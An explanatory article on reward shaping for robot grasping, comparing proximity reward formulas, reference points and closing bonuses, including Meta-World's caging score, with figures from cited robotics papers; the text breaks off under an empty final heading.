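# Reward shaping for robot grasping: how proximity rewards speed learning and how they distort it

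## Why a robot learning to grasp is given extra reward

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward based on what happened, and adjusts itself to collect more reward, so nobody has to work out the right movements in advance. Reward shaping adds extra reward to help the program find a good solution sooner. In robot grasping, the extra reward often depends on how near the gripper is to the object and whether it closes once there. Engineers commonly run the trials in simulation, as *A roadmap for AI in robotics* (2025) describes, because a simulator can supply enough of them, and then test the result on the physical robot.

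### An arm, a gripper and a cube

A designer wants a robot arm with a two-finger gripper to pick up a small cube. The arm is on a table, and the cube is somewhere within its reach.

The *state* describes the situation at a given moment: the angles of the robot's joints, the opening of its gripper, and the cube's position and orientation. In each state, the robot takes an *action*. Zhang, Andrussow and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Tactile Sensing for Learning Reach and Grasp*, trained a robot almost exactly like this one. Each of its actions consists of eight numbers, seven joint positions and one gripper width, and the program picks a new set twenty times a second. The rule that turns states into actions, called the *policy*, is usually a neural network, and learning means changing the network's parameters.

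The robot's trials are called *episodes*. Each one starts with the arm and the cube in some initial position and ends after a fixed number of steps, and then everything has to go back to a starting position. This takes almost no effort in simulation, but on hardware a person may have to reset the robot by hand, as in *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026). *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017) used episodes of 150 steps of 50 milliseconds each, so the simulated arm had 7.5 seconds for each attempt.

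After each step the robot receives a *reward*, a single number. The simplest choice for the cube is 1 when it has left the table and 0 otherwise; Popov and colleagues drew the line at 3 cm for a Lego brick. Training does not aim at the next reward alone. It aims at the *return*, the sum of the rewards over the episode, in which a *discount factor* γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

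Discounting makes earlier lifts worth more. If γ is 0.99 and the robot receives a single reward of 1 when it lifts the object, a lift at step 40 is worth 0.99⁴⁰, or about 0.67, and a lift at step 120 is worth about 0.30.

The *value function* gives the return that a policy will collect on average from a given state onwards. A state in which the fingers surround the cube has a high value even if it has earned no reward yet, because a lift will probably follow. Many algorithms estimate such values and use them to improve the policy. The algorithm that Popov and colleagues used estimates a value for each combination of state and action. It fits that estimate to the reward of the current step plus the discounted estimate for the next step, then shifts the policy towards actions with higher estimates. Over many repetitions, a reward at the end of an episode raises the estimates for the movements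 that led up to it.

### The exploration problem

A *sparse reward* is zero except on success, such as a reward of 1 for lifting the cube. An untrained policy moves more or less at random. Until it lifts a cube, every reward in the data is 0, so there is no basis for valuing one action above another and the policy has no direction in which to improve. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) makes the same point about manipulation on real robots, where a binary success signal gives little gradient for exploration.

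A robot moving at random has to get several steps right in order before it receives its first reward. The chances in this table are invented to show the arithmetic.

| What has to happen | Chance per episode, given the rows above |
|---|---|
| The gripper comes within closing distance of the cube | 1 in 50 |
| The fingers end up on opposite sides of it | 1 in 10 |
| The gripper closes while they are there | 1 in 5 |
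| The arm rises with the gripper still shut | 1 in 10 |

Multiplied together, these probabilities give 1 in 25,000. At 7.5 seconds an episode, that is about 52 hours of uninterrupted motion for one expected success, and there is still a 37% chance that 25,000 episodes will include no success. If the designer also gives a small reward for reaching the cube, one episode in 50 earns it, or one every six minutes or so. Once the policy reaches the cube every time, the chance of a complete lift is 1 in 500. The robot still has to do all four things, but it can learn them one after another.

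Real odds depend heavily on the set-up, and for some set-ups they are better than the invented ones. Popov and colleagues trained a simulated arm to grasp and lift a brick from sparse reward alone. Using an algorithm that updated its networks 40 times per step, they got their first successful grasping policies after about 300,000 steps, or 2,000 episodes, which is roughly four hours of arm time. With a single update per step, only a few of their controllers had learned to grasp after a million steps, and when the task grew to picking up the brick and stacking it on another, sparse reward alone failed. So a robot can learn to grasp without extra reward, but extra reward shortens training. It saves more time on longer sequences, because each added step multiplies the odds against succeeding by chance.

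Holding an object can be hard even when the gripper is in a sensible place. Zhang and colleagues computed grasp positions in advance and put them through a demanding stability test in simulation, and only about 15% passed. The early, random phase of learning is a further problem on a physical robot, where *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* describes learning from scratch as likely to be highly unsafe as well as slow.

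### Task reward, shaping reward and proxy

The 1 for a lifted cube is the *task reward*, which represents what the designer wants. A *shaping reward* is anything the designer adds to the task reward to guide learning. A *proximity reward* is a shaping reward that depends on the distance between the gripper or fingers and the object, and a *closing bonus* is a shaping reward for closing the gripper near or around the object. The name "proximity reward" is in current use. *ETac* (2026), which presents a simulator for touch sensing, trains a robot hand with a reward of that name alongside rewards for contact and for the finished grasp.

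Zhang and colleagues separate the task reward from the shaping reward. The task reward comes only at the end of the episode, when the simulator lifts the arm, pushes the object with random forces, waits, and gives up to 1,000 points in proportion to how long the object stays in the grip. The shaping reward comes at every step. It gives points for approaching the object, touching it with both fingers and applying gripping force, and subtracts points for pressing too hard. They say the shaping reward is meant to speed up convergence, and they deliberately make it much smaller than the task reward.

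The gripper's distance to the cube is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in the reward in place of the intended outcome, which is lifting the cube. Rewarding nearness is useful as long as nearness tends to lead to lifting, but training increases the proximity reward whether or not it does.

Shaping can therefore speed up learning, because informative rewards arrive early, but it can also distort behaviour, because the policy is now maximising a different sum of rewards. Popov and colleagues, who relied on shaping for their hardest task, warn that shaping "typically alters the solution to the optimization problem".

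*AtomicRL* (2026) describes both effects in experiments on LIBERO-LONG, a benchmark of long manipulation tasks. Dense rewards, which are given throughout a task, sped up early learning, when the policy rarely succeeded. Their benefit shrank as the policy improved, and with the paper's own training algorithm, a sparser reward for each completed subtask gave better results. The paper suggests that lasting extra rewards may dilute the success signal and shift training towards local gains, so it reduces their weight as training goes on. This explanation is plausible, but it is inferred from the success rates, and the ablation does not isolate it. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) warns that a dense reward based on a poor estimate of progress can steer the policy into states that look right but still fail. The quality of the distance measurement therefore matters for a proximity reward.

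### Where the distance comes from

A robot can use proximity information in its reward and as an input to its policy. The reward needs the distance only during training, because rewards aren't needed once the policy is finished, while a policy that takes the distance as an input needs it every time the robot runs. The input also affects learning speed. Popov and colleagues gave the policy the relative position of the brick and gripper, and when they gave only the brick's own position instead, training needed two to three times as many steps.

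A simulator makes both uses easy. It already holds the exact position of every object to compute the physics, so it can find the distance by subtraction. *ProxiDex* (Bai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses exact object positions to calculate how near each region of a robot hand is to the object. *Closing the Reality Gap* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) goes further and computes simulated touch from the distances between the object and a dense set of virtual sensing points on the hand.

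On a physical robot, the joint sensors and the known geometry of the arm determine where the fingers are, but the sensors provide no information about the cube until the robot touches it. After contact, fingers that stop before they meet probably have something between them. Motor current also rises with the force the motor exerts, and Zhao and colleagues convert this current into joint torque, so they don't need separate torque sensors.

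Software usually has to estimate the cube's position from camera images. In Bai and colleagues' system, the tracking software produces about 10 estimates a second while the policy runs at about 28 steps a second, and the hand tends to block the camera's view of the places where it will make contact. Zhang and colleagues simulated two kinds of camera error. The first changes from step to step, and a short memory of recent frames lets the policy reduce the resulting uncertainty. The second is a constant offset, such as a badly calibrated camera would produce. More frames don't reduce this error because it is the same in every frame, and touch sensing helped more in that case.

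The researchers then tested policies on a real arm. Policies that had camera estimates but no touch data succeeded on a can, a box and a banana in 18%, 46% and 26% of simulated attempts, but in none of 20 real attempts per object. When the researchers had the gripper close on a fixed command after the policy had finished, success rose to 30%, 35% and 45%. So the arm had often reached a workable position, but the policy's closing of the gripper had not carried over from simulation. Policies that also received the overall force on each finger succeeded in 65%, 45% and 70% of attempts without the fixed command.

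Another option is to put a distance sensor in the finger, where the hand cannot block its view. Optical sensors emit light and measure either how much returns or how long it takes to return. Capacitive sensors measure how a nearby object disturbs an electric field, and the reading depends on the object's material. Chang, Aumann and colleagues (2026), in *ToFTouch*, consider capacitive sensors better suited to detecting people. Their device has three time-of-flight sensors, each returning a 4 × 4 grid of distances 60 times a second. Using a hand-written controller and no learning, they had a gripper pull an item out of clutter when the item sat 2 cm higher or lower than expected. Without the sensors, the gripper failed all ten attempts in both cases, and with them it succeeded in nine of ten.

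In the same experiments, readings were unreliable below 1 to 2 cm, the range in which a gripper has to close, and overheating corrupted the data. Because nobody had calibrated the mounting, the gripper stopped on average 1.6 cm away from the nominal depth even when the item was exactly there. *Design and Benchmarking of A Multi-Modality Sensor for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) tested a fingertip with a camera behind transparent skin, which begins to register objects at 20 to 40 mm, and found that surface texture, colour and reflectivity affect its distance estimates.

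In *Self-Supervised Anchoring of Fingertip Sensing to Proprioception and Proactive Actions*, Motoda, Murooka and colleagues (2026) put reflective distance sensors and force sensors on a two-finger gripper and trained policies to imitate 50 human demonstrations per task. The policies used the sensor readings as input, and there was no reward. Adding both kinds of sensor to the cameras raised success at picking up a cup from 11.7% to 61.7% and a sponge from 35.0% to 51.7%, but lowered success at moving a pen from 31.7% to 20.0% and at opening a lid from 43.3% to 28.3%. A separate training stage, in which the network learned to relate the sensor readings to the robot's pose and upcoming movements, brought the average over the four tasks to 75.0%, compared with 30.4% for cameras alone. Because the comparison added distance and force sensing together, it is unclear how much of the gain came from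 distance sensing.

The researchers got disappointing results when they analyzed the distance signal by itself. In the last two seconds, a simple linear predictor using the raw readings explained 33% to 51% of the variation in the time left before contact. When they applied it unchanged to new recordings of the robot at work, it did far worse on the cup and the sponge than guessing the average. The sensors' resting value also drifts, which the researchers had to correct for in a further test.

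A designer cannot rely on simulation alone for all this. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors*, list depth sensors, colour cameras, touch, contact and force among the signals that are hard to simulate well enough for the learned behaviour to transfer. Their method trains on the real robot with extra sensors that only the value estimates use, while the policy receives only the readings it will have after training. A proximity reward can be split in the same way, so that the reward uses exact distances while the policy receives imperfect readings, provided that something can supply the exact distances during training. A simulator can do this without extra equipment. On a real robot, as Popov and colleagues point out, finding the bricks takes extra instrumentation, and any error in its measurements becomes an error in the reward.

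## How a distance reward draws the gripper to the object

A proximity reward is calculated from a distance d, usually the straight-line distance in metres between a point on the gripper and a point on the object. NVIDIA's *Custom Reward Functions*, a tutorial on training simulated robots, computes a robot's position error this way. The designer still has to choose a formula that turns d into reward, whether to reward d itself or the change in d, and which two points to measure between.

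### From distance to reward

The simplest distance reward is −d, where d is the distance from the gripper to the object, so the penalty shrinks in proportion as the gripper gets closer. Hu and colleagues used this reward on a real robot, locating the object with colour segmentation and a depth camera. *ETac* subtracts two terms from the reward, the distance from the hand to the object and the sum of the distances from each fingertip to the object.

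Other formulas give 1 at the object and fall towards 0 far away. With exp(−10d), the reward shrinks by just under 10% for every extra centimetre. SAPIEN's *Basic Manipulation*, a tutorial for a robot simulator, uses 1 − tanh(10d) to teach an arm to reach for a cube. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises steeply from 0 and levels off at 1, so this reward drops quickly near the cube and is almost flat beyond 30 cm.

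The formula 1/(1 + 9(d/m)²) has a longer tail. The designer picks a margin m and decides how much reward should remain at that distance. For a remaining reward of 0.1, the multiplier is 1/0.1 − 1, or 9. *Meta-World* (2019), a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks, often uses this shape, although the multiplier misprinted in its appendix would make the reward negative at the margin.

The table uses m = 0.30. The last three columns give the slope of each formula, as the reward gained per centimetre of approach.

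| Formula | Reward at 0.30 m | At 0.10 m | At 0.02 m | Gain per cm at 0.30 m | At 0.10 m | At 0.02 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −d | −0.30 | −0.10 | −0.02 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| exp(−10d) | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 0.005 | 0.037 | 0.082 |
| 1 − tanh(10d) | 0.005 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.001 | 0.042 | 0.096 |
| 1/(1 + 9(d/m)²) | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.006 | 0.050 | 0.037 |

The slope of the reward matters more than its size, because the algorithm has to learn whether moving closer was better than doing something else. At 30 cm, a centimetre of progress adds only 0.001 under 1 − tanh(10d), a difference that ordinary variation between episodes can easily hide. A gripper that starts half a metre away gets nearly as little guidance as it would from a sparse reward. At 30 cm, the long-tailed formula adds about six times as much per centimetre.

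Close to the object, the order reverses. The tanh and exponential rewards are steepest at contact, and each rises by about 0.10 over the last centimetre. The long-tailed reward is steepest at around 6 cm and flattens as the gripper gets closer, so it rises by only 0.01 over the last centimetre. This is a weak signal where a small error decides whether the fingers fit around the cube. The −d reward changes by the same amount with every centimetre, so it guides the gripper from any distance but gives no extra incentive for precision at the end.

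A designer can also change the number 10. With 1 − tanh(5d), the slope is about nine times as large at 30 cm and roughly half as large at 2 cm.

Some recent rewards deliberately flatten part of the curve. One function in *FOCUS* (2026), which rewards bringing an object to a target, treats every distance below 2 cm as 2 cm, so moving the object any closer adds no reward. *GOTT* (2026) penalises the distance from each part of a robot hand to the object's surface but caps each distance at 10 cm. Beyond that, moving a finger slightly closer doesn't reduce the penalty, so something else has to bring it into range. The simulation library code in ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.utils.rewards.common* defaults to a bell-shaped curve that falls to 0.1 at the margin. With a margin of m = 0.30, it would give 0.77 at 10 cm and 0.99 at 2 cm, which makes it even flatter near the object than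 the long-tailed formula.

*Task-Oriented Grasping Using Reinforcement Learning with a Contextual Reward Machine* (2025) uses −exp(d) so that the reward changes rapidly at long range and gradually near the object. If d is in metres, though, the slope is only about a third greater at 30 cm than at 2 cm, so the formula behaves much like −d.

### Rewarding closeness or rewarding progress

All of these formulas base the reward on the gripper's current distance from the object, so the robot receives it again at every step. Suppose the gripper starts 30 cm from the cube and moves straight to it. Under −d, with d in meters, the rewards total −4.35 at 1 cm per step and −1.35 at 3 cm per step, which favors a faster approach. Under 1 − tanh(10d), a gripper that stops 2 cm short receives 0.80 at every step until the episode ends, so hovering near the object can become worthwhile.

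The alternative is to reward the *change* in distance, calculated as the previous distance minus the current one. Over an episode, each intermediate distance is added once and subtracted once, so the total reward is the starting distance minus the final distance. Before discounting, both approaches to the cube therefore earn 0.30, as does a roundabout one, while waiting earns nothing. The proof, given later, that a suitable difference of potentials leaves the best policy unchanged relies on the same cancellation.

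Rewarding progress toward the object works only if moving away loses as much reward as moving the same distance closer gains. *Towards Vision-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Motion Control* (2015) gave an arm +1 whenever it got closer to its target and −1 whenever it got farther away, regardless of how far it moved. Covering 30 cm in thirty small steps then earns 30, but ten larger steps earn only 10. An arm could earn even more by repeatedly taking three small steps in and one large step back, gaining 2 per cycle while ending where it started. The paper describes the reward as a first step that needed more study. The example settings in DexForce's *Reward Functors*, a guide to reward functions for simulated robots, have a milder version of the same imbalance, weighting progress at 2.0 and retreat at 0.5.

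A reward for change in distance also gives the robot no reason to stay once it has arrived. *A Support-Enhanced Granular-Jamming Gripper for RL-based Grasping with Continuum Manipulators* (2026) deals with a flexible arm that can swing straight through the target region. Its approach term rewards each reduction in distance, and separate terms reward entering the region, slowing down near the target and staying there, so that the soft gripper has time to enclose the object.

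*Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Robot Arm Manipulation with Efficient Training Data* (2019) rewards a suction cup with one term for how close it is to the object after an action and another for how much closer it has come. The first term keeps rewarding a cup that stays close, and the second adds immediate credit for the move that brought it there.

### Which point on the object

SAPIEN's tutorial measures the distance from the end of the arm to the cube's position. This works well for a small cube and a two-finger gripper, as long as the reference point on the arm lies between the fingertips, so that a distance of zero means the cube is between the fingers.

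Rewarding the gripper for approaching an object's centre works less well for a dinner plate. When a plate 26 cm across lies flat, the gripper can grasp it only by the rim, 13 cm from the centre. Under the reward 1 − tanh(10d), where d is the distance to the centre in metres, a gripper at the rim earns 0.14 per step, while one 3 cm above the centre earns 0.71 even though there is nothing to grasp there. Measuring to the nearest point on the plate's surface removes this preference for the centre.

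*Towards Affordance-Aware Robotic Dexterous Grasping with Human-like Priors* (2025), which trains a hand with 24 motors, still penalises the distance from the hand to the object's centre. *DexRepNet++* (2026) instead adds up the distances from all the fingertips to the object's surface. Its approach reward is 0.1 × (1/(10d + 0.25) − 1), where d is that sum in metres. The reward is nearly −0.1 when the hand is far away, zero when the distances add up to 7.5 cm, and 0.3 when every fingertip touches the object. It rises most steeply just before contact.

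#### The signed-distance experiment of 2022

Mosbach and Behnke (2022) compared the two reference points directly in *Efficient Representations of Object Geometry for Reinforcement Learning of Interactive Grasping Policies*. They simulated an arm with a five-fingered hand and used 78 objects from the YCB set, a standard collection of scanned household items that includes a die, a knife, a plate and a cracker box. Each object fell onto a table in a random pose. The robot took 30 actions per second and had ten seconds to raise the object by 20 cm. They trained the robot in 16,384 copies of the simulation at once.

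Their reward for the distance is 1/(d + 0.025), where d is again the sum of the fingertips' distances to the object. These distances come from a *signed distance function*, which gives the distance from any point to the object's surface and is negative for points inside the object. Computing it from a detailed model at every step would be slow, so the researchers calculated the values in advance on a grid with 5 mm spacing. Looking up the distances for all 16,384 copies then took 0.31 milliseconds.

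The distance term is worth 1.9 per step when all five fingertips are 10 cm from the surface, 13.3 at 1 cm, and 40 at contact. The other two parts of the reward are a height term, which rises from about 2.3 on the table to 25 at the target height, and a bonus of 5,000 for reaching that height, which ends the episode. These values leave some room for hovering at the object instead of lifting it to the target, since 300 steps of full contact would add up to 12,000 before discounting. A discount factor of 0.99 would keep that total below 4,000.

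Mosbach and Behnke trained policies with three versions of this reward: one using the fingertips' distance to the object's surface, one using their distance to its centre of mass, and one with no distance term. They used three random seeds for each. Without the distance term, performance was drastically worse. The height term remained, but it stays constant until the object moves, and most random hand movements don't move the object. Policies trained with the centre-of-mass distance learned faster than those with no distance term, but their success rose more slowly than with surface distance and ended lower. Mosbach and Behnke report these results as average learning curves and don't give figures for the differences.

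They attribute the difference to a bias in how the hand grasps. The centre-of-mass reward always draws the fingers to the same point, where the hand often can't grip large or irregular objects. The curves average over all 78 objects, so they don't show whether those shapes caused the gap. Another comparison in the paper fits the explanation, though it varied the policy's inputs and not its reward. Policies that observed only the object's centre of mass lifted the plate in 74% of attempts, compared with 95% for policies that observed the fingertip distances. Both lifted the apple every time.

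Mosbach and Behnke call the surface reward unbiased because it prescribes no particular grasp. It doesn't favor any position or orientation of the hand, but the summed reward is highest when all five fingertips touch the object, and an object as small as a die has little room for them.

#### Catching with the farthest finger

Four years later, surface distance did well again in a much faster task. Shukla, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Catch It All!*, trained a seated humanoid robot to catch thrown objects, underhand and overhand, with a hand that has 20 controllable joints. Their main grasping reward is

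exp(−10(D − r)),

where D is the distance from the object's centre to the *farthest* fingertip and r is the object's approximate radius. Subtracting r treats the object as a ball, which saves computing the true surface distance. The researchers consider this accurate enough for their seven simple training shapes.

A reward based on the farthest fingertip's distance penalizes a single distant finger more than a reward based on the sum of the distances. Suppose four fingertips touch the object and the fifth is 10 cm away. The distances add up to 10 cm, as they would if all five fingertips were 2 cm away, so the sum-based reward is the same in both cases. The farthest-finger reward is 0.37 in the first case and 0.82 in the second.

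This term is negligible while the object is in flight, since it is less than 0.0001 at 1 m from the surface. A separate term, exp(−2d), where d is the distance between object and palm, is still 0.14 at that range and rewards the arm for moving closer. The shallow curve guides the approach and the steep one guides the closing of the hand, so the designer doesn't need a single formula that suits both.

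Shukla and colleagues then replaced the fingertip term with alternatives and kept the other rewards. In the palm-distance version, they doubled the weight of the palm term instead. The stability reward, which they took from earlier work on catching, grows the longer the object stays in the hand. The contact reward rises with the number of fingers touching the object, up to three, and adds a bonus for palm contact once at least two fingers touch.

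All the policies received the object's exact position during training. The researchers tested each one on 32,768 throws in the training simulator and on 1,280 in a second simulator with different contact physics, where they added observation noise and camera delay. The figures are percentages of throws caught.

| Grasping reward | Training simulator, underhand | Training simulator, overhand | Second simulator, underhand | Second simulator, overhand |
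|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palm distance only | 73.8 | 58.5 | 16.2 | 8.2 |
| Stability in the palm | 17.1 | 31.2 | 18.0 | 10.2 |
| Finger and palm contact | 9.0 | 22.9 | 5.8 | 3.4 |
| Farthest fingertip to surface | 79.5 | 60.0 | 81.6 | 22.1 |
| Farthest fingertip plus contact | 33.1 | 31.1 | 15.3 | 1.1 |

In the training simulator, palm distance does nearly as well as the fingertip reward. In the second simulator, success at underhand catching falls to 16.2% with palm distance but holds at 81.6% with the fingertip reward. A likely reason is that palm distance rewards getting the object into the hand but not any particular way of closing the fingers, so the policy can learn a closing motion that only works in one simulator's physics. The researchers did not test that explanation.

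The contact rewards did badly, even though touching an object is closer to grasping it than being near it is. A contact reward is zero until the gripper touches the object, so it brings back some of the exploration problem that the distance reward was supposed to solve. This does not explain why adding a contact reward to the fingertip reward cut underhand success from 79.5% to 33.1%. The combined version also halved the fingertip term's weight from 4 to 2, so the weaker distance signal may be part of the cause.

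The paper's margins of error, about half a percentage point in the training simulator, are consistent with testing a single policy on that many throws. They don't cover variation between training runs, so the small gap between 58.5% and 60.0% could disappear if someone repeated the training. The gap between 16.2% and 81.6% is much harder to attribute to luck.

For the physical robot, the researchers trained a second policy to imitate the fingertip-reward policy from noisy camera estimates. It caught 38.9% of underhand throws and 36.1% of overhand throws of nine unfamiliar objects. An expert operating the robot remotely caught 3 of 44. The researchers did not test policies trained with the other rewards on the real robot, so the evidence that the surface reward transfers better comes from simulators.

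### Direction, fingers and obstacles

A distance reward is the same whether the gripper is 3 cm above a cube or 3 cm to its side, and whether its fingers are open or closed. A robot can therefore collect most of the reward while moving to a position from which it cannot grasp the cube.

Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Pregrasp Manipulation of Objects from Ungraspable Poses*, studied a large box lying flat, which the gripper cannot grasp however close it gets, because the box is too wide to grip from above and has no clearance underneath. Their reward combined −d, measured to the box's front surface, with the angle to which the box tilts. The distance term kept the arm in contact with the box, and the tilt term rewarded it for using that contact to raise one side. With both terms, an arm with a ball-shaped tip learned to push the box against a wall and pivot it upwards, so that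 another gripper could grasp the raised side.

Another remedy is to write the order of movements into the reward. According to *Meta-World+* (2025), the reward in the first version of the Meta-World benchmark guided the gripper through a fixed sequence: move above the object and open, descend once directly overhead, then close once within a set distance. The benchmark's designers wrote this reward for one task and adapted it to the others by removing steps. It worked reasonably well on some tasks, but on others even a policy that maximised the reward would not have succeeded often.

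A simpler way to make a distance reward depend on direction is to weight each axis separately. Nagpal, Krishnan and Yu (2020) tried this in *Reward Engineering for Object Pick and Place Training*, a small project on a simulated arm, using the gripper's distance to the goal position rather than to the object. With the default reward, the gripper tended to press down on the table when the object or goal lay on it, so they added a penalty for vertical distance. When they penalised distance along all three axes, with the most weight on one horizontal direction, training converged after about 400 rounds instead of 650. A version with a fixed penalty for each misaligned axis produced a path that followed the axes one at a time, but it took about 700 rounds. When those penalties were ten times larger, the arm stopped moving vertically at all, because the penalty for leaving the other axes was too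 large.

For a hand with several fingers, a single overall distance also doesn't specify where each finger should go. *Dexterous Manipulation Transfer via Progressive Kinematic-Dynamic Alignment* (2025) gives each fingertip its own contact point and withholds the grasp reward until every fingertip is within 6 cm of its point, so that a few fingers can't make contact while the others lag behind. *FlashDexRetarget* (2026) uses a recorded human hand as its reference and penalises a robot fingertip only for being farther from the object than the human fingertip was at the same moment, so a finger that the human kept away from the object doesn't have to touch it.

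The timing of a proximity reward also matters. *DexTaG* (2026) rewards fingertip proximity only when a contact signal triggers the reward, and compares two sources for that signal. With measured touch, the hand completed 64.5% of a reference movement with a marker pen and 62.2% of one with a hammer. With a signal from motion-capture geometry, which counted any fingertip within 20 mm of the object as touching, it completed 48.6% and 29.9%. The pen results varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 24 points for the geometric version. But measured touch did better with both objects, and the proximity formula was the same, so the 20 mm threshold seems to be a poor substitute for detecting actual contact.

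Straight-line distance also doesn't account for obstacles, including the object itself. *GraspARL* (2022), in which a robot learns to grasp a moving object, found that a robot rewarded only for distance easily collides with its target, because differently shaped objects need different clearances. It added a reward that depends on the object's geometry. The 2019 suction-cup reward subtracts points whenever the object shifts. *GOTT* penalises sliding or turning the object while the hand makes contact, and found this penalty important for stable behaviour on the real robot.

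With a fixed obstacle, the robot may have to move away from its target before it can reach it. Suppose a pillar stops the gripper 10 cm short, and going round takes ten steps at 20 cm from the target. Under −d, the detour earns 1.0 less than staying at the pillar, but ten steps at the target make up the difference, so the best policy still goes round. This policy is hard to discover because each small move away from the pillar lowers the immediate reward. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), which trains a simulated arm to reach a point among pillars, keeps −d but adds a reward for every reduction in distance, without penalizing increases to match. It also gives a bonus for arriving within 3 cm, partly to offset the reward lost on the detour. On its own, the progress reward would let the arm gain reward by moving back and forth. The −d term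 counteracts this by penalizing the arm for every step it is away from the goal.

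## How a bonus for closing the gripper works

When two fingers close symmetrically, the point midway between their tips doesn't move, so a distance reward measured from that point is the same whether the gripper is open or closed. Once the gripper is around the cube, the distance reward is at its maximum and gives the robot no incentive to close the fingers.

Early in training, closing the gripper can even lower the reward. An untrained robot rarely centres its gripper well on the cube, so one finger tends to reach the cube first and knock it aside. If that puts the cube 2 cm from the midpoint, the reward 1 − tanh(10d) falls from 1 to 0.80. This drop gives the algorithm some evidence that closing is a mistake. Evidence that closing helps would come from a successful lift, which the robot hasn't managed yet.

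Mosbach and Behnke based a reward on the distance from the fingertips to the object's surface, which draws the fingers inwards. But that reward peaks when the fingertips touch the object, so it adds nothing for the squeeze a two-finger gripper needs before it can lift.

### Why the bonus has to depend on position

A bonus for closing the gripper can reward a robot more for closing it immediately than for grasping the cube. Suppose the robot receives 0.5 for every step its gripper is shut, wherever the gripper is. In a 150-step episode where reaching the cube takes 40 steps, a robot that shuts its gripper at the start and keeps it shut receives 75. A robot that keeps its gripper open until it reaches the cube, then closes it around the cube, receives 55.

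Closing the gripper takes no skill and earns reward from the first step, so the policy will probably learn it before it learns anything about the cube. The robot then reaches the cube with its fingers together and can only bump into it. Opening them would mean losing reward. A large reward for lifting could outweigh the 20 points, but the robot has to discover lifting first, which it can't do with the gripper closed. This argument is based on the reward values, and how often the problem occurs in practice depends on how often the algorithm keeps opening and closing the gripper at random.

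*SkillS* (2022), a paper on combining simple robot skills into longer behaviour, includes a reward that has part of this problem. The reward for lifting the arm with closed fingers multiplies a height score by a grasp score. Half of the grasp score depends on how far the fingers have closed, and the other half on a sensor that detects a grasp. An empty gripper that is fully closed and raised to 18 cm therefore earns 0.5 per step out of a possible 1. A wide object would probably lower the first half of the grasp score, since it keeps the fingers from closing all the way. This matters little if the skill is only meant to raise a closed gripper, but as a closing bonus in a grasping task, the reward would give half its maximum for closing on nothing.

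*Learning from Guided Play* (2021) rewards closing the gripper in two separate ways. It treats opening and closing the gripper as small tasks of their own, and the robot succeeds at the closing task just by sending the command to close, wherever the gripper is. When the task is to lift a block, the shaping reward encourages the gripper to close once it has reached the block.

A designer can increase the bonus gradually as the gripper approaches the object or switch it on at a threshold. The code in *FOCUS* multiplies its closing bonus by exp(−d/0.05), with d in metres, so the robot can get 82% of the bonus at 1 cm from the object, 37% at 5 cm and 2% at 20 cm. The robot therefore gets over a third of the bonus for closing 5 cm too early, after which it has to open its fingers again to get around the object. A threshold avoids that, but the robot learns nothing about closing until it passes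 the threshold, so it needs another reward to bring it there. Meta-World combines a graded score for position with a threshold for closing.

### Meta-World's caging score

Meta-World has 50 tasks for a simulated Sawyer arm with a two-finger gripper. Its current rewards measure how well the fingers *cage* the object, or surround it so that closing them would trap it.

The calculation starts with a *tolerance function*, which turns a measurement into a score. The designer chooses a range of acceptable values and a margin. Inside the range the score is 1. Outside it, the score is

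1/(1 + 9q²),

where q is the distance outside the range divided by the margin. This is the long-tailed distance formula with a flat top added, and it leaves a score of 0.1 one full margin outside the range. The code calculates the margins from the positions of the gripper and the object, so the same function works for different layouts.

The released code uses this formula, which keeps every score between 0 and 1. The version in the Meta-World paper's appendix does not, apparently because of a misprint. ManiSkill's corresponding function also returns 1 within the bounds and a value between 0 and 1 outside them. It is adapted from a Google DeepMind library that Meta-World also drew on.

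In the pick-place task, the arm picks up a small object and carries it to a target. The code takes three measurements for this task. Each finger pad should be between 1.5 and 5 cm from the object's centre, on its own side, along the line in which the fingers close. The gripper's midpoint should be within 0.5 cm of the object in the other two directions. The code then passes each measurement through the tolerance function.

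To combine scores, Meta-World uses the *Hamacher product*:

H(a, b) = ab/(a + b − ab)

This is a graded version of "and". If either score is 0, the result is 0, and if one of them is 1, the result equals the other. Two scores of 0.5 give 0.33, which is more than the 0.25 from multiplying them and less than their average of 0.5. The algorithm therefore receives a larger reward than multiplication would give when several conditions are only partly met, but a good score still doesn't make up for a bad one.

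The formula has a convenient property when the scores come from the long-tailed function. Turning the Hamacher product upside down gives

1/H = 1/a + 1/b − 1,

and for each individual score, 1/a is 1 + 9q². Combining all three measurements therefore gives a caging score of

C = 1/(1 + 9(q₁² + q₂² + q₃²)).

So C is again a long-tailed distance reward, but the distance combines three errors, each divided by its own margin. If two measurements are perfect and the third is off by a full margin, C is 0.1, whereas scoring each measurement separately and averaging the scores would give 0.7.

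Closing the gripper earns a bonus only when C is above 0.97. Suppose the gripper starts 20 cm directly above the object, with both finger pads already in range. C is 0.68 when the midpoint is 5 cm too high and 0.95 when it is 2 cm too high, so the robot gains nothing by closing at either height. C passes 0.97 when the midpoint is about 1.6 cm too high.

The grasp score, here called G, is then

G = ½ (C + H(C, g)),

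where g is the closing effort, from 0 for no effort to 1 for full effort, and the code replaces g with 0 if C is 0.97 or less. The first half of G rewards getting into position and the second half rewards closing there. A perfectly placed open gripper scores 0.5, and full closing effort raises that to 1.

The closing effort comes from the robot's command, whether or not the fingers have moved. The code uses a separate variable for the distance between the fingers, which appears later in the pick-place formula. The paper's appendix seems to use the letter g for both, which could mislead anyone rebuilding the reward from the paper. If g meant finger opening in the formula above, the robot would earn its closing bonus by keeping the gripper open.

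### What each stage is worth

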